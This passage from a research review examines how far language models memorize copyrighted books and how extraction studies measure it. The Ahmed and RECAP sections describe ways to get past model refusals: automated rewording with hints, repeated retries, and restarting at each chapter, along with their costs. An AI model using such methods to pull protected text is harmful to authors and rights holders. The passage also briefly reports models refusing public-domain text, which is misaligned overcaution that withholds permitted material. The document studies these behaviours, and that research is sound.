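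Filters also affect outside measurements of memorization. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RECAP*, built an automated system that rewords refused requests and gives the model hints about what its attempts are missing. The system got past most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals, but Gemini's passages from copyrighted books scored 0.212 on ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of the original appears in the same order, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4.1. Duarte and colleagues attribute Gemini's low score to filters that act after generation.

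Their results for public-domain books give this explanation some support. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.255 on those books, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.371. Larger models usually memorize more, so poor memorization is unlikely to be the whole reason for Pro's low scores. The remaining refusals could account for some of the gap, and counting the replies that ended in RECITATION would help separate the effect of refusals from that of filtering. Liu and colleagues also attribute some of Gemini's lower scores in their study to output filters.

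### System prompts and filters in the same test

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, quote a rule from the system prompt of Microsoft's Bing Chat. The rule told the model that it "must not reply with content that violates copyrights" in books, news articles or song lyrics. Such a rule needs no index of protected works, but the model must follow instructions reliably and be able to tell which texts the rule covers.

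Wei and colleagues tested system prompts, MemFree and several other methods in a benchmark called CoTaEval. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, on news articles so that it would memorize them. Then they gave the model the opening of each article and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures, which covered exact copying, near-copying and similarity of meaning. They also asked the model about facts in the articles, because copyright doesn't protect facts and a good method should leave them available.

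The win rate below is the chance that a method does better than another randomly chosen method on a given article and measure. It ranks the methods but does not show how often each one prevented copying.

| Method | Win rate | Score on facts in the blocked articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94 |
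| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53 |
| Unlearning, highest win rate | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00 |

R-CAD retrieves the protected text during generation and lowers the probability of words that this text makes more likely. Its score on factual questions looks perfect only because it was usually inactive while the model answered them. When the researchers made it retrieve the relevant article every time, the score fell to 5.7.

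MemFree blocked exact matches well but near-copies poorly, as one would expect from Ippolito and colleagues' results. The system prompt made the model refuse more often, but the model still produced some long copies.

Neither MemFree nor the system prompt was consistently better. In another test, Wei and colleagues placed the protected article in the prompt, as a chatbot with web search might do. On news articles, the system prompt scored higher than MemFree with the 7B model (59.1% to 45.7%), but MemFree scored higher with the 70B version (62.8% to 28.4%). These are old models, and newer ones may follow a copyright rule more consistently.

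CoTaEval probably understates the value of filters to ordinary users. Every test began with part of a protected article, but most users aren't trying to get a copy of anything. GitHub says under 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, so a filter can block many of those matches and leave nearly all other suggestions alone. A programmer who wants to avoid copying has no reason to evade the filter by renaming variables in French. The company can also add a work to the index when its owner complains, without retraining the model or removing the facts it learned from the work.

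These filters offer no protection once people can download the model's weights. MemFree, for example, is a short piece of code that changes token scores before the program picks a token, and anyone running GPT-Neo can leave it out.

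## Four commercial models tested on thirteen books in 2025

Researchers who test a commercial model through the company's interface can only send prompts. They can't remove its filters or undo its refusal training, so they have to get past both at once. Ahmed and colleagues ran such a test from mid-August to mid-September 2025 on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3.

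The researchers tried to extract thirteen books. Eleven are under copyright in the United States, including *The Hobbit*, *Beloved* and *The Hunger Games*, and two are in the public domain, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most were books that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, had memorized heavily, so extraction was more likely to succeed than it would be with books chosen at random.

The researchers gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If the reply roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers had to get past the refusal before continuing.

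### Why nv-recall counts only long stretches

An output of many thousands of words will share short phrases with almost any novel. Both *A Game of Thrones* and GPT-4.1's attempt to continue it contain the words "A shadow emerged from the", but the sentences continue differently.

Such matches occur even with text outside a model's training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some not. The model reproduced the next ten tokens about a quarter as often for passages outside the training data as for those in it.

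Ahmed and colleagues designed their measure, near-verbatim recall or nv-recall, to leave short matches out. A program compares the output with the book as follows:

1. It finds the runs of words that appear in both texts in the same order.
2. It joins runs that lie within two words of each other, then discards anything shorter than 20 words.
3. It joins the remaining blocks if they lie within ten words of each other, then discards anything shorter than 100 words.
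4. It adds up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divides by the length of the book.

nv-recall = (matching words in long blocks) / (words in the book)

The program joins matching runs because a different comma or a missing word would otherwise break a long copy into pieces. In one passage of *Frankenstein*, such small differences split Claude's output into six runs. The runs span 150 words of the novel, and the program counts 141, leaving out the words in the gaps.

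The measure tends to undercount copied text. An isolated, perfect copy of 90 words does not count, text in the wrong order may not count, and a passage that the model repeats counts only once. The researchers accepted this undercounting because they did not know what the companies had trained on. Saying that they extracted a passage implies that it was in the training data, and only a long match can support both claims.

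They also tested a negative control, Gareth Brown's novel *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, which was published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models got past the opening step, so the researchers had no long output to compute nv-recall on. Cooper and colleagues now propose setting a threshold by running the same procedure on comparable unseen text, and one book is a small sample by that standard. The small sample hardly matters for the longest matches, which run to thousands of words.

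### What the models produced

The most striking results are for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs below are for the repeated requests to continue. The researchers describe the cost of getting past the refusals as very low.

| Model | Complied directly? | nv-recall | Longest block, in words | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
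| Grok 3 | Yes | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues use these percentages in their summary of the study. A detailed table in the paper lists slightly lower ones (92.3%, 74.0%, 69.0% and 3.9%, in the same order), but the differences don't affect the argument.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to continue the book, although it contained nearly all of the text. The researchers had supplied only the opening, so the rest must have come from the model's weights. In this case, at least, the refusal did not mean that the model was unable to reproduce the book. Claude also produced almost all of both public-domain books and of *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States.

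The refusal made the text harder to get. The researchers needed 258 attempts to get a good match to the opening of *Harry Potter* from Claude and 5,179 from GPT-4.1. Two other books took far fewer attempts, six for *1984* with Claude and 24 for *The Hobbit* with GPT-4.1.

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case, though. Of the 45 runs in the paper's detailed table, 34 recovered 10% of the book or less. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which produced about three-quarters of *Harry Potter*, recovered no more than 9.4% of any other book. Claude recovered 0.1% of *Catch-22*. Extraction of Courtney Milan's romance *The Duchess War* failed at the opening step with all four models. This variation fits Sag's argument about uneven memorization, and it would be wrong to treat 95.8% as typical of what a model retains.

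A small percentage of a long book can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced comes to about 3,700 words.

The results don't rank the models, because Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the settings separately for each one and mostly ran the procedure once per book. They warn against concluding that Claude memorizes more than the others. They also acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a novel than spending $120 to extract an imperfect copy from a model.

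### Ninety days later

The researchers told the four companies about their results on September 9, 2025, and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. On November 29 the researchers noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. Companies also retire old models for other reasons, and no evidence links this removal to the disclosure. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the procedure still worked on some of the systems, though the researchers did not say which ones.

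Retiring a model stops people from extracting books from it, but its successor may have learned from the same books. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a model released in 2026. The 2025 results show that a model can have long texts memorized even when it refuses to reproduce them, but they don't show how much text today's models have memorized.

### What a failed extraction shows

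In the *Harry Potter* run, GPT-4.1 announced the end of the first chapter and then refused to continue. It had generated only 4,315 words, of which 3,182 counted as near-verbatim matches. Its 4.0% score is roughly the length of one chapter divided by the length of the book, so it doesn't show how much of the rest the model had memorized.

The researchers tried again, starting over at each chapter and repeating requests that GPT-4.1 had refused. They recovered more text this way, so 4.0% is a lower bound. They also found that GPT-4.1 could refuse a request and then fulfill the same one after a delay. In an informal trial, they extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT web application, which they could not do reliably through the developer interface.

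Low scores can come about in quite different ways, and the word counts help to tell them apart:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro on *The Hobbit*, 5.2%.** It generated only 5,721 words, and 4,921 of them matched. The output was mostly Tolkien, but there was little of it.
- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire*, 35.6%.** It generated 96,703 words, of which 73% matched, and then the run reached its limit on requests. The book is about twice that long.
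- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet on *Beloved*, 2.0%.** It generated more than 100,000 words, and almost none of them were in long matches with Toni Morrison's text.

Only the result for *Beloved* suggests that a model had not memorized the text. Even there, once Claude strayed from the novel, it was continuing text it had made up, so the test did not fairly measure whether it could reproduce the later chapters.

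The weight of a failed extraction attempt as evidence depends on how likely the method was to succeed if the model had memorized the book. Suppose a model is equally likely to have memorized a book or not, and a method recovers memorized books nine times in ten. If the method fails, the probability that the model has memorized the book drops from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose that refusals end 95% of attempts, whether or not the model has memorized the book, and that the other 5% always succeed on a memorized book. A failure then lowers the probability only to about 49%. GPT-4.1's run on *Harry Potter* resembles the second case for everything after chapter one.

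Cooper and colleagues are stricter. They use their test to claim that a model has memorized a passage, but never to claim that it hasn't, because a model can memorize a passage and still be extremely unlikely to produce it. Using the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, they calculated the probability that the model would produce particular 50-token passages of books. For some books, a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ was enough to support a claim of memorization, because comparable passages that the model had never seen scored even lower. No feasible number of attempts would generate such a passage, so every extraction test through a chat interface would fail even though the weights hold measurable information about the text.

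I would still draw a limited conclusion from *Beloved*, because Claude recited *1984* from end to end under the same settings.

 Claude had evidently not memorized Morrison's novel as firmly as Orwell's, and that is as far as the failure goes.

### Refusal rates and recovery in RECAP

Duarte and colleagues, who described the automated system RECAP in October 2025, also measured how often each model refused a plain request to continue a passage. This allows a closer look at how refusal relates to memorization. They tested three of the models in Ahmed and colleagues' study, plus DeepSeek-V3, an openly released model. The scores below are ROUGE-L scores on copyrighted books, and DeepSeek-V3's final score is derived from the four-model average.

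| Model | Refused plain requests | Score from plain requests | Score with RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 96.2% | 0.008 | 0.624 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.2% | 0.027 | 0.212 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9% | 0.179 | 0.468 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.6% | 0.139 | 0.54 |

Claude refused most often and also had the highest score once RECAP got past its refusals. RECAP recovered about 3,000 passages of 40 tokens each from the first *Harry Potter* book, while the best of the simpler methods recovered 75 using the same model weights.

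Claude's score of 0.008 is a sign of suppression, because Qwen-3 32B, a smaller open model, scored 0.131 on the same kind of request.

Refusals explain much less of GPT-4.1's low starting score of 0.179, since it refused only 2.9% of plain requests. Like the ChatGPT model of 2023, it may often have replied to the opening of a passage instead of continuing it.

RECAP gives a model a summary of each passage, the names of the characters and the first sentence, and a second model compares the attempt with the original and describes what is wrong. This much help could lead a model to reconstruct a passage it had not memorized. To check, Duarte and colleagues ran RECAP on five novels from 2025 that the models could not have seen, and recovered at most one passage per book from any model. They also had another model look for hints that gave away too much, and it flagged 6.2% of the summaries and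 4.0% of the feedback. The passages are shorter than the usual 50 tokens and may contain up to five mismatches, but hints and chance can't plausibly account for thousands of them from one book.

The same evidence helps interpret GPT-4.1's result of 4.0%. RECAP recovered more than 2,000 passages of the first *Harry Potter* book from the model, and the whole book is a little under 3,000 passages long by a rough conversion from words to tokens. GPT-4.1 had probably memorized most of the book, but Ahmed and colleagues' main test didn't show this because the model refused at the end of chapter one.

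### Why Gemini refused in one study and complied in the other

Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 85.2% of Duarte and colleagues' plain requests, yet it continued books for Ahmed and colleagues even though they made no attempt to get past a refusal. GPT-4.1 almost never refused Duarte and colleagues, but Ahmed and colleagues needed between five and nearly 10,000 attempts to get past its refusals, depending on the book.

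The most likely explanation is that the requests were different. A model trained to refuse can turn down one request for a text and comply with another request for the same text. Duarte and colleagues asked for passages from throughout the books they tested, while Ahmed and colleagues began with the opening and then asked the model to continue the text it had started.

The settings differed too. Ahmed and colleagues triggered Google's recitation filter in their early Gemini runs and adjusted their procedure until this happened less. Duarte and colleagues used a classifier to separate refusals from real attempts, and it may have counted some blocked or empty replies as refusals. Google could also have changed the service between the two tests. Nobody has tested both kinds of request under the same conditions, so it isn't known how much each difference contributed.

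A refusal rate therefore depends on both the model and the kind of request. Gemini refused the requests to recite books in one study but not those in the other, and a court or an author could not determine from either result what the weights contain.

### Public-domain books as a comparison

An older method is meant to distinguish refusal from inability without bypassing any refusals. In *LLMs and Memorization* (2024), Mueller, Görge and colleagues asked seven chat models for text from 20 popular copyrighted books and 20 popular public-domain books. A model that can recite both but refuses to recite protected work should produce much more of the public-domain books, while a model that can't recite should produce little of either.

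The researchers counted the characters in near-verbatim matches longer than 160 characters, a threshold they borrowed from a German law on online platforms. GPT-4 produced about 775 such characters per copyrighted book and 33,034 per public-domain book. OpenGPT-X, a small European model, produced 0.3 and 0. GPT-4 could evidently recite at length but mostly did not recite copyrighted books, while OpenGPT-X showed almost no ability to recite either kind.

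The ratio of copyrighted to public-domain text a model reproduces is limited evidence of the effect of refusals. GPT-4 produced 2.3% as much copyrighted text as public-domain text, and Alpaca, a small model that almost never mentioned copyright, had nearly the same ratio (2.2%). Alpaca produced very little of either, averaging 3.6 characters per copyrighted book and 158.5 per public-domain book. Public-domain books are widely available on the web, so models probably see them more often in training, and this alone could produce a gap.

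Mueller and colleagues therefore also read and labeled samples of the replies. GPT-4 often cited copyright when it refused, which supports the view that its gap came partly from refusals. It also wrongly refused 18% to 19% of the requests for public-domain text, and still produced long matches from copyrighted books in about 7% of its replies.

The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show a weakness in the method. When Duarte and colleagues used plain requests, it scored 0.051 on public-domain books and 0.008 on copyrighted ones, so by this comparison it would appear unable to recite. With RECAP, its score on the public-domain books rose to 0.819. Claude had been refusing to recite even books that anyone may copy, so its low scores on both kinds of book didn't measure what it had memorized.

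## Fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1: recall or reconstruction?

A chat model can fail to recite a book without refusing the request. If a user supplies the plot of a chapter and asks for the chapter in the novelist's style, the model will usually write new prose. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that three commercial models, after being fine-tuned to expand plot summaries, began to reproduce long passages of books that were not in their fine-tuning data. They concluded that the text was already in the weights.

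Six months later, Cooper argued that the study's main percentages are not a valid measure of memorization. The models may have recalled some long passages, but many of the matches are only a few words long. A capable model working from a detailed summary could choose the same short phrases as the novelist by chance. Cooper wrote the critique after plaintiffs and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the study in copyright cases.

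### From summary to passage

Liu and colleagues split each book into passages of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o summarized each passage in about half as many words, naming the characters and keeping the events in their original order. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn the summaries back into the passages. To test a model, they gave it summaries of a book left out of its fine-tuning and generated 100 outputs from each summary.

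The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned the models on other books by the same author. For the other 51, they fine-tuned the models on Haruki Murakami's novels, then gave them summaries of books such as *Twilight* and *Sapiens*.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o followed the instructions and wrote its own version of each scene. It averaged 7.36% on bmc@5, the study's main measure, and its longest verbatim run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35.24% on the 30 same-author books and 48.54% on the 51 others. The highest scores include 85.1% for Gemini on *Sapiens*, 85.9% for GPT-4o on *Twilight* and 91.9% for GPT-4o on *Coraline*. In single outputs, GPT-4o reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* and 462 of *Twilight*.

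The Murakami-trained models were tested on a different group of books, which includes most of the big bestsellers, so their higher average doesn't mean that training on Murakami's novels is especially effective at getting models to reproduce other authors' books. When the researchers replaced Murakami with other authors in five randomly chosen pairings, the scores hardly changed.

Refusals don't explain GPT-4o's low score before fine-tuning, because the model was doing the task. A test that counted only refusals would not have detected the problem, as with ChatGPT in 2023.

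### How bmc@5 adds up short matches

The abbreviation stands for book memorization coverage, with a minimum match of five words. A program calculates it as follows:

1. It finds every run of five or more consecutive words that an output shares with any part of the book.
2. It removes words that the output could have copied from the prompt, meaning those in a run of at least five words that also appears in the summary. If fewer than five words of a match remain, it drops the match.
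3. It marks the remaining words as covered in the book.
4. It repeats this for all 100 outputs from every summary, counting each word of the book once.

bmc@5 = (words of the book covered by at least one output) / (words in the book)

Suppose a whole book consists of this invented sentence of 20 words: "Nora locked the ferry office at noon and walked along the harbor wall until she could hear the bell again." The summary in the prompt reads: "Nora locks the ferry office at midday, then takes a walk along the harbor wall, listening for the bell." Three of the model's outputs contain these sentences:

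- "Nora locked the ferry office and pocketed the key."
- "That afternoon she walked along the harbor wall, counting gulls."
- "She waited until she could hear the bell across the water."

The first output matches five words of the book, the second another five and the third another six. No match shares five consecutive words with the summary, so the program removes none of them. The score is 16/20, or 80%, although no output contains more than six words of the book in a row. A writer who had never seen the book could easily have produced all three sentences from the summary.

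If the summary had included the exact words "walked along the harbor wall", the program would have removed that match and the score would have been 55%. The removal step therefore catches text copied word for word from the prompt, but not text copied with a change of tense or slight rearrangement.

Real books are much longer, but the models also get many more attempts. The 81 books contain about 24,000 passages, so each model produced about 2.4 million outputs. The nv-recall measure from Ahmed and colleagues' study would score the invented book at zero, because all the matches are too short.

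The pooling also affects the study's figure for the longest "memorized block", which is 3,761 words for GPT-4o and *The Hunger Games*. The program built this block by joining adjacent stretches of the book that different outputs had covered. The longest run in any single output was the 467 words mentioned above.

### Short matches and helpful prompts

Cooper first objects that the five-word minimum is far below the usual 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Adding up many short matches doesn't solve this if each one might be a coincidence.

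Cooper points to 24 of the study's 243 combinations of book and model. These have bmc@5 scores between 20% and 51%, yet no output contained more than 20 consecutive words of the passage it was supposed to reconstruct. The results for individual books show how misleading the score can be:

| Book | Model | bmc@5 | Longest run in one output, in words | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Client* (John Grisham) | GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20 | 0 |
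| *Conversations with Friends* (Sally Rooney) | GPT-4o | 45.1% | 21 | 1 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* (Joan Didion) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 400 | 147 |
| *Slouching Towards Bethlehem* (Joan Didion) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 32.8% | 406 | 49 |

Coverage suggests that GPT-4o memorized more of Grisham's thriller than either of the other models memorized of Didion's essays, but the long runs of matching text suggest the opposite. Coverage may be higher for Grisham and Rooney because they use more phrases that a model would produce anyway. Even before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 12.4% on Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* and 4.2% on Didion's *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

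The last two columns leave some copying out because they compare each output only with the passage its summary described, while bmc@5 compares it with the whole book. GPT-4o could therefore have reproduced a longer stretch of *The Client* from another chapter, but the 47.2% score alone doesn't show that it did.

The second objection is prompt leakage, where the prompt supplies part of the text that the researchers are trying to extract. Liu and colleagues found that, on average, a summary included 57% of the names in its passage and about 20% of the passage's content words, which exclude common words such as "the". It also gave the events in order. Cooper argues that a good model can use this material to reconstruct short runs of the book's text, as in the example of Nora and the ferry office.

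GPT-4o had further help from a system prompt, which Cooper found in the researchers' released code. The prompt told the model to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. The paper did not mention this instruction, and the code for Gemini and DeepSeek does not appear to include it, so the three models' coverage scores are not strictly comparable.

Fine-tuning on Murakami rules out the possibility that a model had merely learned Grisham's style from Grisham's other books. But the model still gets a detailed summary of each passage of *The Client*, and any phrases it can assemble from that summary count as reproduced text.

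### The control that would measure false positives

Short matches can still be useful evidence of memorization if researchers know how often they occur without it. Researchers can measure this with a negative control, such as the unseen novel in Ahmed and colleagues' study, where any match is a false positive. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), memorization researchers are generally less willing to accept false positives than to miss memorization.

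A negative control for this study would use books published after the models were trained. The researchers would summarize these books, give the summaries to the fine-tuned models and calculate bmc@5 as usual. If the models scored 10% on the unseen books, reconstruction from the summaries would not account for most of a 48% score, and memorization would be the obvious explanation. If they scored 40%, the 48% would be very weak evidence of memorization.

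Such books are not hard to find, but they need some preparation. Cooper and colleagues paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They matched *The Hunger Games* with Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which came out after the model's training cutoff. The new novel repeatedly quotes Poe's "The Raven", which a model may well have memorized, so the researchers removed quotations they could trace to older sources. They used the highest-scoring passage of Collins's new prose to set the threshold for *The Hunger Games*.

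The method does not always find evidence of memorization. The scores for another book, *Killer Instinct*, overlapped almost entirely with those for its unseen partner. A similar pairing would be especially useful for bmc@5, because the amount of accidental matching probably depends on the author's style and genre.

### Woolf, synthetic stories and a score of 19.4%

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's public-domain books and, separately, on 5,736 short stories generated by a GPT model, which they attributed to an invented author. They then gave both sets of models summaries of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Models fine-tuned on Woolf reproduced about as much of Margaret Atwood's novel as models fine-tuned on copyrighted books, while those fine-tuned on the synthetic stories reproduced much less. The researchers took this to mean that the models recall books because the fine-tuning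 data overlaps with their earlier training, and that practice at expanding summaries does not explain the results.

The difference is large, but the scores after synthetic fine-tuning are well above zero:

| Results for *The Handmaid's Tale* | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bmc@5 after Murakami | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% |
| bmc@5 after synthetic stories | 19.4% | 28.2% | 20.3% |
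| Longest run after Murakami, in words | 425 | 326 | 244 |
| Longest run after synthetic stories, in words | 18 | 64 | 90 |

Liu and colleagues describe the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction" in their abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference that accepted the paper for 2026. Cooper replies that a score of 19.4% can't be close to zero in a control if it would count as nearly a fifth of the book in the main experiment.

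"Near-zero" fairly describes GPT-4o's long runs. Its longest was 18 words, the same as before fine-tuning, even though its coverage score, bmc@5, had tripled from 6.3%. This is a good reason to trust the long runs and distrust the coverage score. "Near-zero" doesn't fairly describe the other two models, whose runs of 64 and 90 words are unlikely to be coincidences.

The synthetic experiment can't serve as a negative control either. All three models had probably seen *The Handmaid's Tale* in training, so their scores may mix real memorization with false positives. Fine-tuning on real novels might also produce more false positives than fine-tuning on synthetic stories, because a model fine-tuned on published fiction may write more like a novelist and produce more of a novelist's stock phrases without having memorized the book.

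The difference in long verbatim runs is harder to explain by style. GPT-4o learned to expand summaries in both cases, but it produced 425 consecutive words of Atwood after fine-tuning on Murakami's novels and only 18 after fine-tuning on synthetic stories. Something in the real novels made the memorized text easier to extract, plausibly their overlap with earlier training data, though the experiment doesn't separate this from other differences between published novels and synthetic stories.

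### What the later version adds

Liu and colleagues have revised the paper several times. The current version includes a breakdown of matches by length, which Cooper had said was missing, so it is presumably later than the version Cooper examined. It doesn't cite Cooper's critique or present the new material as a reply to it.

One addition is an estimate of how high bmc@5 goes by chance. The researchers paired each of the 30 same-author test books with three unrelated books. When they compared the texts in each pair directly, the average score was 0.90%. It rose to 11.10% when they instead compared the test book with outputs the fine-tuned models had written from summaries of the unrelated book.

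The first figure shows that two published books share few five-word phrases. The second is more relevant because it includes the effect of pooling 100 outputs per summary. It is well below the 35.24% average for the same 30 books, so generic phrases alone don't explain the results.

But the second test doesn't account for prompt leakage. In the main experiment, every model worked from a summary of the right book, which could help it guess names and events. A summary of *Atonement* won't help a model guess those in *Pachinko*. The test also covers only the 30 same-author books. The other 51 include more romances and thrillers, which may produce chance matches more often.

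The 11.10% also gives some support to Cooper's worry about style. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7.0% on those 30 books when given the correct summaries, but the fine-tuned models matched the books more often even when writing about something else. Fine-tuning on real books seems to have made their ordinary phrasing more like that of published books in general.

Even this incomplete allowance for chance matters for a few books. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 19.6% on Ian McEwan's *On Chesil Beach*, less than two standard deviations above the average for unrelated books, and its longest run was 33 words.

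Liu and colleagues also tested whether summaries that gave away more of the original led to longer verbatim matches. For each passage and model, they measured how much the summary overlapped with the original in word sequences, content words, names and overall meaning, then compared these measures with the longest verbatim match in the model's 100 outputs. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, every correlation was between −0.03 and 0.09, so there was no noticeable effect.

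This is useful evidence about long matches, but Cooper was mainly concerned with short ones. A summary might help a model produce dozens of six-word matches without affecting the longest match. Those matches would all add to bmc@5, which this analysis did not include.

A correlation can also miss help that is about the same for every passage. Suppose every summary lets a model reconstruct an extra 15% of its passage. Coverage would be too high for every book, but the correlation would be zero because every passage got the same help. The summaries all came from the same instructions, and most shared a similar number of word sequences with the original. To detect a constant effect, researchers need books the models have not seen.

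In the Murakami experiment, 76.6% of the covered words are in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6% are in matches longer than 50 words. The average score is 48.54%, so matches of five to nine words cover roughly 37% of a typical book, and matches longer than 50 words cover roughly 2.7%. These last two figures are estimates because books differ in length and coverage.

Most of the headline coverage therefore comes from the kind of match that Cooper considers unreliable. Some of these matches may still be real recall, since a model that has partly memorized a page might reproduce it in broken pieces that look the same as chance matches. The average also hides large differences between books. Long matches cover 68.9% of *Coraline*, which neither chance nor a helpful summary could plausibly explain.

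### The result that is still missing

The available comparisons each lack something that was present in the main experiment:

| What the model had practiced on | Which book the summaries described | bmc@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4o before fine-tuning) | The book being scored | 7.36% |
| Real books | A different book | 11.10% |
| Synthetic stories (GPT-4o) | *The Handmaid's Tale*, the book being scored | 19.4% |
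| Real books | The book being scored, published after training | Not measured |

The negative control in the last row could turn out higher than any other row, since it combines practice on real prose with a detailed summary of the right book. The results for Zadie Smith's *On Beauty* are a reason to take this possibility seriously. All three fine-tuned models scored between 25% and 28% on it, and none produced more than 19 consecutive words of a passage when given its summary. Those scores could reflect weak memorization or be roughly what an unseen novel would get.

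Two other findings from the study also leave open whether the models recalled the text or reconstructed it. The three models' scores for individual books are very similar, with correlations of at least 0.90, and the models tend to cover the same words. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared training data. But the models also received the same summaries, and phrases that one model can easily reconstruct are probably easy for the others too.

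The correlation with popularity is better evidence of memorization. Books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (rank correlation 0.704), as one would expect if the models saw those books more often in training. But popular authors may also write in plainer, more predictable language, so this correlation can't replace a test on unseen books.

Until someone runs that test, scores such as 48.54%, or the 85% to 90% in the paper's abstract, should not be read as the share of a book that a model has memorized. If only long matches counted, the average would fall to a few percent, though *Coraline* would still have a high score.

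### The price of a patchwork

Cooper also objected that the researchers had not reported their costs. Cooper estimated that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 per book, at OpenAI's discounted rate for large batches. Ahmed and colleagues spent a little less than $140 to extract nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude, mostly in long stretches and in the right order.

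For that money, a user of the fine-tuned model would get about a hundred books' worth of text with fragments of the novel scattered through it. The user would need a copy of the novel to write the summaries, and also to find the fragments and put them in order. This seriously weakens the researchers' suggestion, part of their fair use argument, that such outputs could substitute for buying the book.

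The cost matters much less to the question of what the weights contain, because a verbatim run of 400 words is equally good evidence of memorization whether it cost one cent or a thousand dollars to produce.

### What the long runs establish

Cooper does not dispute that the longest passages are real extraction. A model could not realistically produce a 200-word verbatim run by rearranging a summary. Cooper also accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorized text.

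The study's results for individual books allow a stricter count, using only the longest run in a single output. For 70 of the 81 books, at least one fine-tuned model produced 38 or more consecutive words from the book (about 50 tokens, the usual minimum). The longest run was 100 words or more for at least 50 books, and over 200 words for at least 22. The 11 books below the minimum include *The Client*, *On Beauty* and *Conversations with Friends*.

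The shortest of these runs may not be evidence of memorization, because the program did not exclude words that also appeared in the summary when it measured the runs, and a run might be a quotation from an older work. But summaries alone don't seem to produce many matches of this length, judging by Duarte and colleagues' test on unseen novels. The models in that test had not had this fine-tuning, so the comparison is imperfect, but it makes runs of 100 words or more very hard to explain without memorization.

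The models sometimes received a summary of one passage and reproduced another from the same book. Such passages accounted for 39.9% of GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, summaries from 23 places led to the same passage. The mistaken passages tended to resemble the requested ones, which suggests that a similar scene can be enough to trigger recall. A summary can't easily supply the exact wording of a passage it doesn't describe, so these errors are some of the best evidence against prompt leakage.

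The results also show a risk for people who fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons. A writer who fine-tunes a model to imitate one author could get a long passage from another author's book without asking for it. The study doesn't establish how often that would happen, because the researchers generated 100 outputs per summary and reported the best matches.

The long runs are weaker evidence about where the companies got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the longest runs. About 90% of those over 150 words had no exact match, but only about 13% were missing when the researchers ignored capitals and punctuation. Most of the text was therefore on the web in some form, so the lack of exact matches does not show that the models learned from complete copies of the books. However, 80 of the 81 books also appear in one or both of two well-known pirated collections,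 Books3 and Library Genesis.

With either source, the text would have been in the weights before fine-tuning began. GPT-4o could not have learned 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* from Murakami's novels. Before it was fine-tuned on those novels, it had never produced more than 26 consecutive words of any test passage, so its earlier outputs did not show how much it could recall.

These results don't show how far OpenAI's instruction tuning kept GPT-4o from reproducing the long passages. GPT-4o wasn't refusing the summaries, and training it on the same task with synthetic stories did not bring out the passages. Isolating the effect of instruction tuning would require the base model, which OpenAI has not released. Meta has released the base model for Llama 3.1 405B, and Liu and colleagues tested it alongside the instruction-tuned version.

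## Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

Meta released both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The instruction-tuned version started with whatever book text the base model had memorized, so any difference between the two comes from the later training. Researchers can run both without the developer's filters or system prompt, which they can't do with GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

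The comparison is only useful for books that the base model could recite to begin with.

### What the base models contain

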